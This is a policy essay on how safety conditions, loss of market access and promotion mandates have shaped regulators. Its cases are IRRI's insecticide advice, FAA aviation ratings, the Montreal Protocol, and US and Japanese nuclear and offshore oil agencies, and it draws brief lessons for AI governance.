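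Genetically modified seed is subject to additional checks. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in force since 2003, generally requires an exporter to get the importing country's informed consent before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for planting. National regulators then decide whether farmers may grow it. IRRI helped develop Golden Rice, which has added genes that let it produce a source of vitamin A. The Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, but the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit on safety grounds in April 2024.

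IRRI's enthusiasm for the crop did not affect that ruling, so the condition was certainly binding. It may still have been unwise, because food regulators in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States had already judged Golden Rice safe to eat, and the children who might have benefited from it are still short of vitamin A.

### The rice that came with insecticide

Quarantine rules cover dangers carried by the seed itself but not the advice that comes with it, and CGIAR's best-documented safety failure began with advice.

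IRRI released its first famous variety, IR8, in 1966. It was short and sturdy and could carry much more grain than traditional rice when farmers gave it fertiliser and water. The institute and national governments promoted it as part of a package that included insecticide, which farmers often applied on a schedule, whether or not they saw pests. In the Philippines, the Masagana 99 programme, launched in 1973, offered farmers cheap loans tied to such a package. Planners feared that dense, well-fed rice would attract insects, and spraying seemed a sensible way to protect farmers' larger investment.

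The brown planthopper, a sap-sucking insect, was a minor pest in tropical Asia until the 1970s, when it began to destroy whole rice fields in the Philippines, Indonesia, India and elsewhere. By a common estimate, Indonesia lost more than a million tonnes of rice to it in 1977.

IRRI first responded by releasing rice varieties that resisted the planthopper. It released IR26 in 1973, but the insects adapted to it within about three years. IR36 followed in 1976, and its resistance lasted longer, though planthoppers eventually adapted to it too in some areas. Many farmers kept spraying insecticide throughout this period.

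#### How spraying made the pest worse

Spraying kills adult planthoppers but not their eggs, which are inside the rice stem. It also kills the spiders and predatory bugs that normally eat the young. When the eggs hatch a week or so later, the new planthoppers find plenty of food and few enemies. Some insecticides also made the surviving females lay more eggs.

Peter Kenmore, an American ecologist who did doctoral research at IRRI in the 1970s, tested this with several colleagues by following insects through the season in sprayed and unsprayed plots in Philippine rice fields. They reported in 1984 that predators usually kept planthoppers at harmless numbers in unsprayed rice, while planthopper numbers in sprayed plots could grow many times larger. E. A. Heinrichs and other IRRI entomologists ran separate trials of commercial insecticides and found that several caused outbreaks.

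At the same time, farmers were using more nitrogen, growing two or three crops a year and planting the same few varieties everywhere. These changes all help planthoppers and probably made the outbreaks larger, but they cannot explain why sprayed plots did worse than unsprayed plots of the same rice beside them.

#### Indonesia's ban

By the mid-1980s, Indonesia's government was spending more than $100 million a year to cover most of the price of farmers' pesticides. When planthoppers threatened Java's harvest again in 1986, Indonesian scientists, including Ida Nyoman Oka, took the evidence to the government, with support from Kenmore, who by then worked for FAO. In November President Suharto banned 57 insecticide products from use on rice and ordered officials to teach farmers to watch their fields and spray only when necessary. The government ended the subsidy by 1989.

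Insecticide use on rice fell by roughly half over the next few years, and Indonesia's rice output kept growing instead of collapsing as officials had feared. Whether the ban raised yields is unclear, because farmers were also adopting IR64, a newer IRRI variety with longer-lasting resistance.

Later evidence supports this. In the 1990s K. L. Heong of IRRI and colleagues asked farmers in Vietnam's Mekong Delta to leave part of a field unsprayed for the first 40 days and compare the harvests. Most saw no difference. After a media campaign spread the idea, farmers in the area cut their spraying from about 3.4 applications a season to 1.6.

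Farmers' health got less attention. Michael Loevinsohn reported in the *Lancet* in 1987 that deaths from causes other than injury had risen by 27 per cent among working-age men in a rice-growing part of the Philippines after insecticides became common. His comparison over time cannot separate the effects of insecticides from those of smoking or changes in record-keeping. The economic evidence is more direct. Agnes Rola and Prabhu Pingali combined field trials with medical examinations of Philippine farmers in *Pesticides, Rice Productivity, and Farmers' Health*, which IRRI published with the World Resources Institute in 1993. They found that leaving pest control to natural predators was usually the most profitable choice once they counted the cost of treating illnesses caused by insecticides.

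#### Did IRRI delay the correction?

IRRI's promotional role explains the original mistake fairly well. The institute wanted farmers to see high yields quickly, and a standard package was easier to spread than training in how to count insects. The role also seems to have shaped the first response, since breeding another variety suited the institute's skills and did not require telling governments that part of its package was harmful. IRRI's scientists published clear results in the early 1980s, about a decade after the first large outbreaks, and the institute did not publish a full account of the health costs until 1993.

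But IRRI did not suppress the evidence. It gave Kenmore a place to work, and its own entomologists published findings that contradicted its earlier advice. An institute that only distributed seed would have had no entomologists to find the problem. Getting governments to act was probably the slowest part. They ran the loan schemes, paid the subsidies, and had to satisfy pesticide companies and their own agriculture officials. IRRI could not withdraw a recommendation that had become national policy.

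The early package fails almost completely on the four questions. IRRI had no written duty to make its advice safe, and the only penalty for bad advice was damage to its reputation. Its scientists did check whether the advice was safe, though nobody required them to. The decision to stop fell to governments that were also promoting rice.

Suharto's government acted because the outbreaks threatened the rice harvest, its top priority, and because the subsidy was expensive and oil revenue had collapsed in 1986. The pesticides had been poisoning farmers for years without prompting a ban. A promoter can quickly correct a harm that lowers the figure it is trying to raise, but the rice statistics did not count farmers' illnesses.

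The correction did not last everywhere either. In a 2012 review, Dale Bottrell and Kenneth Schoenly described new planthopper outbreaks that occurred across tropical Asia, including Indonesia, as cheap insecticides returned to the market. Indonesia had banned a fixed list of products, and companies were free to sell new ones that did the same damage.

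## Where has the loss of access made states comply?

Governments have many times withdrawn access to civil aviation from countries that were careless about safety, and they wrote a similar threat into the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In both fields, most countries that faced a real loss of access fixed the problem, though some took years and at least one may have stopped complying again. Suppliers have rarely withdrawn nuclear help, vaccines or seed because a recipient was careless.

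### Who inspects and who closes the market

When a Thai airliner lands in Tokyo, the Japanese authorities rely mainly on Thai officials to license the crew and check the maintenance. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the basic treaty of civil aviation, makes each government responsible for its own airlines. It also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that writes the minimum standards.

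ICAO launched compulsory audits of governments in January 1999, amid widespread concern about how well they were overseeing aviation safety, according to its *USOAP Background and Evolution*. By 2025 it had audited 187 states, which together oversee 99 per cent of international traffic. The auditors assess eight elements of a government's work, including its aviation law, its surveillance of airlines and its handling of safety problems. Staffing is a common weakness. ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024* puts the score for qualified technical personnel at about 63 per cent, and records that ten audits or similar activities were postponed at the states' request.

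A bad ICAO audit has few direct consequences. ICAO publishes the results, red-flags any significant safety concern that the state does not fix quickly, and otherwise tries to arrange help. It cannot stop an airline from flying. The convention also tasks ICAO with fostering the growth of air transport, so if it could ground airlines, it would be in much the same position as the IAEA's Board.

Individual governments impose the penalty, because no scheduled airline may enter a country without its permission. The United States has used this power since 1992 through a programme run by its aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) explains that the programme rates foreign regulators against ICAO's standards rather than American ones. A small team, including safety inspectors and a lawyer, usually spends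 a week with the foreign regulator. If the team finds serious gaps, the FAA holds final talks at which the regulator can present its corrections. A country that meets the standards on all eight elements gets Category 1, and one that fails on any element gets Category 2. Two-thirds of the regulators in the early assessments fell short (FAA, 2024).

### What a downgrade does

Under Category 2, a country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add routes or frequencies, or switch to larger aircraft. American airlines also have to stop *codesharing* with them, which means selling seats on a partner's flight under their own flight number.

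The freeze costs airlines money even if they are safe, because the FAA is rating their government. Airlines therefore have a strong reason to press the government for more inspectors. The penalty is also fairly easy to impose because passengers keep the flights they already have. Officials would probably hesitate to ground every Mexican airliner at American airports, since that would strand thousands of people.

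| Country | Lost Category 1 | Regained it | Time taken | Main reforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 14 months | Full-time flight inspectors |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | More than 9 years | A new regulator, and fresh checks on airlines |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | Almost 28 months | A revised aviation law and FAA technical help |

India's regulator had too few inspectors of its own, so it borrowed pilots from the airlines it supervised. The government created 75 posts for full-time flight inspectors, with pay meant to attract experienced pilots. Air India and Jet Airways flew to the United States and wanted to expand there, so the delay was expensive for them.

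#### Thailand's two deadlines

Thailand took far longer, although its problems had been public since early 2015. Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reports that the country met only 21 of the 100 criteria that ICAO's auditors inspected that January. Japan, South Korea and China soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO issued its red flag in June. The government replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, which began rechecking the airlines one by one, and ICAO lifted the flag in October 2017.

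The FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December 2015 because of a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying the transport of hazardous goods, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). The lower rating stayed in place for seven and a half years after ICAO was satisfied. Once the FAA began a reassessment in November 2024, Thailand needed only about five months to deal with the 36 findings, according to *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade*, a statement by the new regulator, CAAT.

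The most likely reason for the difference is that Thai airlines had much more to lose in Asia. Thai Airways had dropped its last American route shortly before the downgrade, and ch-aviation reported that no airline was flying between the two countries when Thailand regained its rating. The pandemic also slowed the process, and the FAA's test is broader than the single concern ICAO flagged, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Bangladesh fits the same pattern. Its national airline gave up its New York route in 2006, and the country was still in Category 2 in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

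#### Mexico's repeat problems

The United States is by far the largest foreign market for Mexican airlines, so the 2021 freeze hurt them. The FAA had found 12 problems, according to Airways, but Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation* notes that the agency never published the details. Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023 to strengthen the regulator. The FAA sent experts several times over two years to help fix the problems, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

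The penalty fell on airline routes while this help continued, so the FAA, unlike the IAEA, could punish poor safety without cancelling safety training.

But the repairs may not have lasted. Mexico had already lost Category 1 for about four months in 2010. In August 2026 the FAA checked 339 items and made 21 findings, mostly about outdated rules and manuals, training, inspection and staffing, according to Quadratín México's *La aviación mexicana recibe informe de la FAA con 21 observaciones* (2026). El Imparcial's *SICT admite que fallas en aviación se repiten desde hace 15 años* (2026) reports that a Mexican official, Tania Carro, admitted that the findings were the same as last time. The FAA plans to announce its decision in February 2027.

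States still respond quickly to the threat of losing access. In September Mexican pilots were warning that a cut to the regulator's 2027 budget would weaken its inspections (De Luna, 2026, *El recorte a la AFAC revive el riesgo de que México vuelva*). A month later, after the findings had arrived, the transport minister promised the regulator much more money and 100 extra operational staff, according to the German aviation press article *FAA-Herabstufung*. Before India's own review in November 2026, its regulator audited four of the country's main airlines and reported serious findings (Hindustan Times, 2026, *DGCA finds ‘serious findings in top airlines’ during audit*).

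A government that cares mainly about passing the next inspection has little reason to pay for good oversight in between. The previous American review of India began in October 2021, according to IANS's *FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight framework this week* (2026), so the gap between inspections can be about five years.

#### How aviation does on the four questions

Governments are legally required to follow ICAO's standards unless they notify it of a difference, and the standard American air transport agreement lets either side suspend the other's airlines if safety lapses. Outsiders check compliance, but the public sees less than the inspectors do. El Financiero's *¿Categoría 1 aérea en riesgo?* (2026) reports that Mexico's regulator has classified the American audits for five years on national security grounds. The penalty for a breach grows with the size of the market at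 stake.

ICAO inspects countries and leaves it to governments to close their markets, so it does not have to punish the members it is trying to help. The FAA also makes its own assessments, but it gains nothing when Mexican airlines add flights. It is not perfectly neutral, because it long had a duty to promote American aviation, and American airlines can gain when a foreign rival cannot add flights or lose when a codeshare ends. Using ICAO's standards limits bias, since a downgraded country can check the FAA's findings against rules it has accepted.

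### How the ozone treaty attached conditions to trade and money

Refrigerators and spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for decades before scientists found that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened the rule, requiring rich countries to stop almost all production and use by 1996.

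Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person got a ten-year grace period. They had to freeze their use of CFCs in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They had done little to damage the ozone layer and did not want to pay Western chemical companies for substitutes. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, for example by refitting a refrigerator factory to use another coolant. Rich countries finance the fund, but its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, mostly for replacing later generations of chemicals.

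The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990 members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. The ban later extended to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it met the Protocol's limits. Taiwan, which could not join because the United Nations does not treat it as a state, followed the phase-out partly for this reason. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and cars, joined in 1992.

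#### When a member falls behind

Each member reports its production and trade every year. If the figures show a breach, the treaty's secretariat or another member can take the case to the Implementation Committee, which has ten members, two from each region. A country can also report itself. The committee negotiates a plan with dates for returning to compliance and sends it to the annual meeting of all the members. The meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade and its access to funding. In its usual caution, the meeting warns the country that other members may stop supplying it with the chemical involved in the breach.

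Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it admitted that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. Its economy had collapsed, and its factories still supplied CFCs to much of the former Soviet Union. The members overrode Russia's objection and barred it from exporting the chemicals outside a group of former Soviet states. They also made international aid payments depend on Russia settling the committee's questions about its data and conduct.

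Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so its funding came from the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects, and later from a group of donor governments that paid its CFC factories to close. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

The condition on aid probably helped, since Russia wanted the money and the committee got better data as a result. But the money itself may have mattered more than the threat to withhold it. If Russia had received no money, the factories would have kept running, so the members had good reason to pay in stages.

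#### The results

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world now uses about 98 per cent less of the ozone-depleting substances it controls than it did around 1990. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the treaty, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

The treaty does well on three of the four questions. Its duties are legal obligations with numbers and dates, a country that breaches them can lose money or trade, and the secretariat and committee check the reports, although governments write them. Independence is only partial because the members judge one another. That matters less than at the IAEA, because the Fund spreads substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and its staff look successful when CFC use falls. Some of those substitutes caused new problems, though.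 Many factories switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members had to agree to cut those too.

### Was the threat what made the difference?

Sceptics can argue that compliance was easy to secure in both regimes. CFC makers quickly found workable substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official American estimates that the original treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, much of that from avoided skin cancer deaths. A country expecting gains that large would have little need of threats to make it comply.

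This is a better explanation of why the United States and other rich countries acted than of why nearly everyone else did. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade ban made staying out unattractive once enough countries had joined, so governments rarely had to use it. That is plausible but hard to prove, because almost every country joined, and the ban, the Fund and cheaper substitutes all arrived within a few years of one another. The members negotiated both the ban and the Fund, which suggests that they did not expect cheap substitutes to be enough.

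Mexican airlines could not easily have replaced the American market with another, but complying with the safety requirements cost little. For India, 75 inspectors probably cost far less than being blocked from expanding in the American market. India would have resisted much more if the safety condition had required it to halve its flights.

Both regimes also started from agreed standards. Governments had written aviation rules together for decades before the FAA began grading countries, and the ozone treaty expressed its goal as limits, in tonnes, on named chemicals. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group never reached such agreement on the additional protocol.

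Breaches were also easier to detect, though not always quickly. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, when reported production was close to zero. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. China tightened its inspections, and emissions fell back. The cheating had been missing from official reports for years, and scientists found it only because the gas lingers in the air and can be measured far from the factories.

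None of the three advantages fully applies to AI. Safer models are not yet a cheap replacement for more capable ones, and governments have not agreed on a technical standard for a safe model. Breaches are only partly visible, because a company can see how customers use a model it hosts but usually not what they do with downloaded weights.

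## Have promotion mandates weakened safety agencies?

The FAA loses little when it freezes a foreign airline's routes. It has had more trouble regulating American airlines, partly because for decades Congress also told it to promote the industry. Other national regulators have had a dual mandate too, as the IAEA still does. These national regulators make a good test because, unlike most alliances, they had legally binding rules, employed inspectors, and could close a plant or ground an airline. On paper they passed the first three of the four questions, so where safety slipped anyway, the first explanation to consider is the fourth, who decides.

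### How promotion can crowd out safety

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If the employer rewards the tasks it can measure, the worker spends more time on them and less on the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may stop teaching whatever the test leaves out.

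Suppose an official has forty weeks a year to review reactor applications, enough for twenty quick reviews of two weeks each or ten thorough reviews of four weeks each. Suppose also that one application in fifty has a serious flaw that only a thorough review would catch, and that one missed flaw in ten eventually causes an accident. Doing only quick reviews would double the number of licences in the annual report, but it would also lead to about one accident per 25 years of work, which may happen after the official has retired.

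Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cannot measure an important task may do better to pay a flat salary than to reward the measurable one. They also concluded that the employer can give the measurable tasks to one person and the others to someone else, so that rewards for the first person don't draw effort away from the second person's work.

Government officials seldom earn a bonus for each licence, but when an industry grows, its agency gains applications, staff and friendlier ministers. The agency gets no such reward for preventing an accident. Officials also tend to share the industry's outlook, since they trained as engineers in the same field and often joined because they believed in the technology. An official who expects nuclear power to replace dirty coal plants may sincerely think that a remaining doubt about a pipe is worth tolerating.

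Promoters such as Gavi and the CGIAR centres also have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. Those reasons are weaker for rare accidents that may be decades away than for accidents likely to happen soon.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 the US Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000), written by the nuclear regulator's own historian, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

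The AEC was under pressure from Congress to show results. Members feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would get ahead, and in 1956 two of them proposed making the agency build six reactors itself. The AEC wanted private companies to build reactors instead, so it needed companies to come forward.

That January a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison had applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. Breeders can make more fuel than they use, but engineers had much less experience with them than with ordinary reactors. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the plant could run there without danger to the public. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony, although the agency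 had not yet decided whether to grant the permit.

The commissioners granted the construction permit in August by three votes to one. One of the majority, Harold Vance, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The permit required the company to settle the open safety questions before operating the reactor. That was a real safeguard, but it is much harder to refuse a licence for a finished reactor than to refuse permission to build one. The plant got its licence. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

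The AEC had also refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. In 1957 Congress made the advisory committee permanent, required the AEC to publish the committee's reports, and ordered public hearings on every reactor application. Congressional staff also considered splitting the agency but advised against it because too few qualified people were available to staff a separate regulator.

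Walker thinks AEC officials saw growth as more urgent than safety, but not as more important. They found it easier to assume that scientists would answer the safety questions than that anyone would build reactors. Holmström and Milgrom's model of incentive pay predicts something similar, although AEC officials were not paid bonuses.

#### The cooling tests

Utilities ordered so many reactors in the late 1960s that the AEC's licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by half. The new reactors were also far larger. Experts realised that if the core of a large reactor melted, it might break through the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. Nobody had tested such a system at full scale. The AEC moved money from research on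 emergency cooling to the breeder reactor programme, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff and advisers.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small tests on a simulated reactor core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency cooling water flowed out through a simulated pipe break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests proved little about working plants. But the AEC tried to keep the results from getting out, even to the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor, and utilities were demanding faster licences.

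The agency then published interim rules for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Critics, including the newly formed Union of Concerned Scientists, attacked the rules, and the AEC had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days. The hearings led to only small changes, which suggests that the rules were better than the process that produced them. The controversy also hid the fact that the regulatory staff had imposed many requirements that the industry opposed.

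#### The split and Three Mile Island

In 1974 Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) into a research and development agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics had long said that an agency promoting nuclear power could not be trusted to regulate it. President Nixon also wanted a separate regulator, but apparently because he hoped it would license plants faster during the energy crisis.

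The NRC had existed for about four years when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A commission appointed by President Carter found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, including some senior staff, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. For example, the NRC could label a problem that affected several plants "generic" and then put off dealing with it. The damaged reactor had been operating for 13 months with some safety issues unresolved.

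The commission's other criticisms had less to do with promotion. The inspectors' manual was so long that many inspectors did not understand what they were supposed to do. The NRC paid too little attention to operators' training because it trusted the equipment. It also had no systematic way to search plants' reports for warning signs. Any regulator could have these faults, but the 1974 split had done little to correct them. Congress had changed the agency's legal duties, but many of its staff and habits came from the AEC.

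### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) opened in 2001 as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also planned the expansion of nuclear power. Officials routinely moved between regulating nuclear power and promoting it, so someone who inspected reactors could be promoting them a few years later.

An early case showed how close officials were to the companies. In 2000 an engineer told the government that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had concealed damage to its reactors. Officials passed his identity to the company, and the public did not learn about the falsified records until 2002.

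The failure to deal with the tsunami risk at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant lasted years. By 2006 NISA knew that a wave higher than the site could cut off all the plant's power. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, while the main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. The company built no new defences, and it gave NISA the figure only on 7 March 2011. The tsunami struck four days later, and three reactors melted down.

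An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and found that regulators had let operators put off safety improvements that both sides knew were needed. Part of the explanation was that NISA, the nuclear regulator, was part of the industry ministry.

But Japan also had a second regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was in the Cabinet Office rather than the industry ministry. In the early 1990s one of its working groups considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. The group asked the utilities to help write the explanation of why this was unnecessary, and the rule did not change. A regulator outside the promoting ministry made much the same mistake. Its staff relied on the utilities for expertise, and moving a regulator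 to another part of the government does not fix that.

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the Environment Ministry. The law restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The new regulator has been much tougher, and in 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it.

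But the separation has since weakened. In 2022 it emerged that the Authority's officials had met privately with the industry ministry to discuss letting reactors run for longer. The following year parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating life into a law that the industry ministry administers. One of the Authority's five commissioners had voted against the change.

### The offshore oil regulator

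The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and regulated the safety of the rigs. It is the main case study in Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a Harvard thesis on whether conflicting duties make regulators perform worse.

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The presidential commission on the spill found many weaknesses at the Minerals Management Service (MMS). The rig's crew had misread a test of whether the well was sealed, and MMS neither required that test nor specified how to do it. The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

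The commission also reported evidence that managers had played down their own scientists' environmental findings to speed up approvals. Some employees' performance plans and cash awards depended on meeting deadlines for leasing or development. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of the kind of reward Holmström and Milgrom warned about. The department's inspector general had also found that some MMS staff accepted gifts from oil companies.

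Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced within a month of the explosion that the department would break up MMS because its three missions conflicted. By October 2011 separate bodies were handling revenue, leasing and safety. The commission blamed the structure, but it also found that MMS lacked money, training and engineering experience as companies moved into deeper and riskier water, and a separate safety agency with the same budget would have had the same problem.

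### The aviation agency before 1996

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the FAA to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. Low-cost airlines were one of the industry's success stories in the 1990s, and ValuJet, among the fastest growing, went from two aircraft in 1993 to about fifty in early 1996. It also had a series of safety problems. In February 1996, FAA staff who had reviewed its record suggested that the airline might need to be certified again, which could have grounded it. The FAA increased its inspections and let the airline keep flying.

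On 11 May a ValuJet plane caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had loaded old oxygen generators into the cargo hold without the required safety caps. The hold had no smoke detector or fire extinguisher. After a fire in 1988, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, had asked the FAA to require both in such holds. The FAA had declined, mainly because of the cost. The Board later listed this refusal among the causes of the crash.

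It is hard to know how much the promotion mandate mattered here. American regulators generally have to weigh costs against benefits, so an agency with no duty to promote aviation might have refused too. The decision not to ground ValuJet is better evidence that the mandate mattered, because the FAA had the information and the power to act but hesitated.

In October 1996 Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed its duty to promote aviation. But the legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, and mainly wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict between promotion and safety. The law still requires the FAA to encourage and develop civil aeronautics.

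Similar problems recurred at the FAA. In 2008, FAA inspectors told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly planes that were overdue for fuselage checks. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a House committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's urging.

But closeness to the industry also helped safety. From 1997 the FAA and the airlines studied accident data together and agreed on which fixes to make first. Over about ten years the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by roughly 80 per cent. Better equipment probably accounts for part of this, but airlines would have been less willing to share data about their own mistakes with an agency they saw as an opponent.

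### Were the mandates to blame?

These four agencies are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show whether agencies with a dual mandate usually do worse. Carrigan tried to find out by comparing 144 US federal agencies.

The performance measure came from the White House budget office, which rated nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan used the part of each rating that measured whether a programme had met its goals and calculated a weighted average for each agency on a scale from 0 to 100.

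| Type of agency | Agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates and does nothing else | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other programmes | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies with mixed duties scored about 9.5 points lower than the others after adjusting for budget size and political leaning. The gap, roughly a fifth of a typical mixed agency's score, was the same when comparing agencies within the same department. Most other combinations of programmes, such as grants alongside another programme, had no clear effect.

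The ratings have weaknesses. Bush administration officials helped produce them, and agencies with a more conservative reputation scored higher, although Carrigan adjusted for this. Only 11 agencies had no duties besides regulation. The scores measure whether agencies met their goals and provide little information about rare accidents. Governments may also give several duties to agencies whose work is already difficult. If so, that difficulty would explain part of the gap.

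Mixed agencies scored almost the same on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on the rest of their work (48.2). If promotion drew attention away from safety, as is usually argued, they should have done worse on the regulatory programmes. The similar scores do not rule out neglect of safety, because an agency can meet its inspection targets and still miss a danger that no target covers, as MMS did with the well test. But they suggest that having two kinds of duty makes an agency worse at all its work, at least by this measure.

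#### Why mixed agencies do worse

The thesis tested a popular explanation that employees with competing goals lose track of what they are supposed to achieve. In a government survey, about 29 per cent of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 per cent elsewhere. Taking this into account reduced the gap by only about 14 per cent, and made almost no difference in comparisons within departments.

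*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff in that position were less sure of their agency's priorities. MMS fits this description, since it sold leases to the oil companies whose rigs it inspected.

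Promoting a technology does not always conflict with enforcing safety. An agency that licenses a reactor and also wants it built has a conflict whenever a safety review would delay construction. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund avoids this conflict because its grants pay factories to do what the treaty requires.

#### The case for keeping duties together

The thesis became a book, also called *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2017), which argues that a joint mandate can still be better than separation. Its main example is MMS, whose history is more complicated than the speeches of 2010 suggested. Before 1982, the US Geological Survey regulated offshore drilling and collected the revenue, but it neglected the collection. Another agency handled leasing, and the two coordinated badly. The Interior Department created MMS to solve both problems.

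The Minerals Management Service put revenue collection and offshore energy in separate divisions, with much of the revenue work in Colorado and the offshore work run from Louisiana. Carrigan therefore doubts that collecting money from oil companies made the inspectors lenient. But the distance between the divisions made it hard for staff to coordinate where they needed to.

The conflict between leasing and safety was more serious, since one division did both. Carrigan accepts that this arrangement allowed development to take priority over safety, but he attributes this mainly to politicians and voters who wanted more domestic oil. According to a review of the book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, Congress almost abolished MMS in the 1990s. After a 1995 law gave companies incentives to drill in deep water, more leases and revenue helped secure the agency's future.

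*Clarity or collaboration* (Carrigan 2018) uses a separate mathematical model to show when joint mandates can be the better choice. Competing goals confuse an agency, but the work behind those goals may need close coordination. For instance, an official deciding which parts of the seabed to lease should know which kinds of well have been failing inspections. If different agencies handle leasing and inspections, that information may not reach the official in time.

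The argument about revenue is convincing and gives good reason to doubt that splitting MMS in three addressed the cause of the spill. The argument about politics is weaker as a defence of joint mandates. Politicians who want drilling can pressure a separate regulator too, but they then have to overrule it, and other people may notice. In a combined agency, managers can settle the matter in an internal meeting. In 1956 Congress learned about the breeder's risks because a separate group of experts had written them down and one commissioner disclosed their conclusions.

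### The nuclear regulator's new mission

Congress and the President are now moving the NRC part of the way back towards promotion. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, with only two senators opposed. The Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would be efficient and not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. Under the new statement, adopted in January 2025, the NRC protects the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of the technology. Governments have made similar changes of emphasis when renaming their AI safety institutes.

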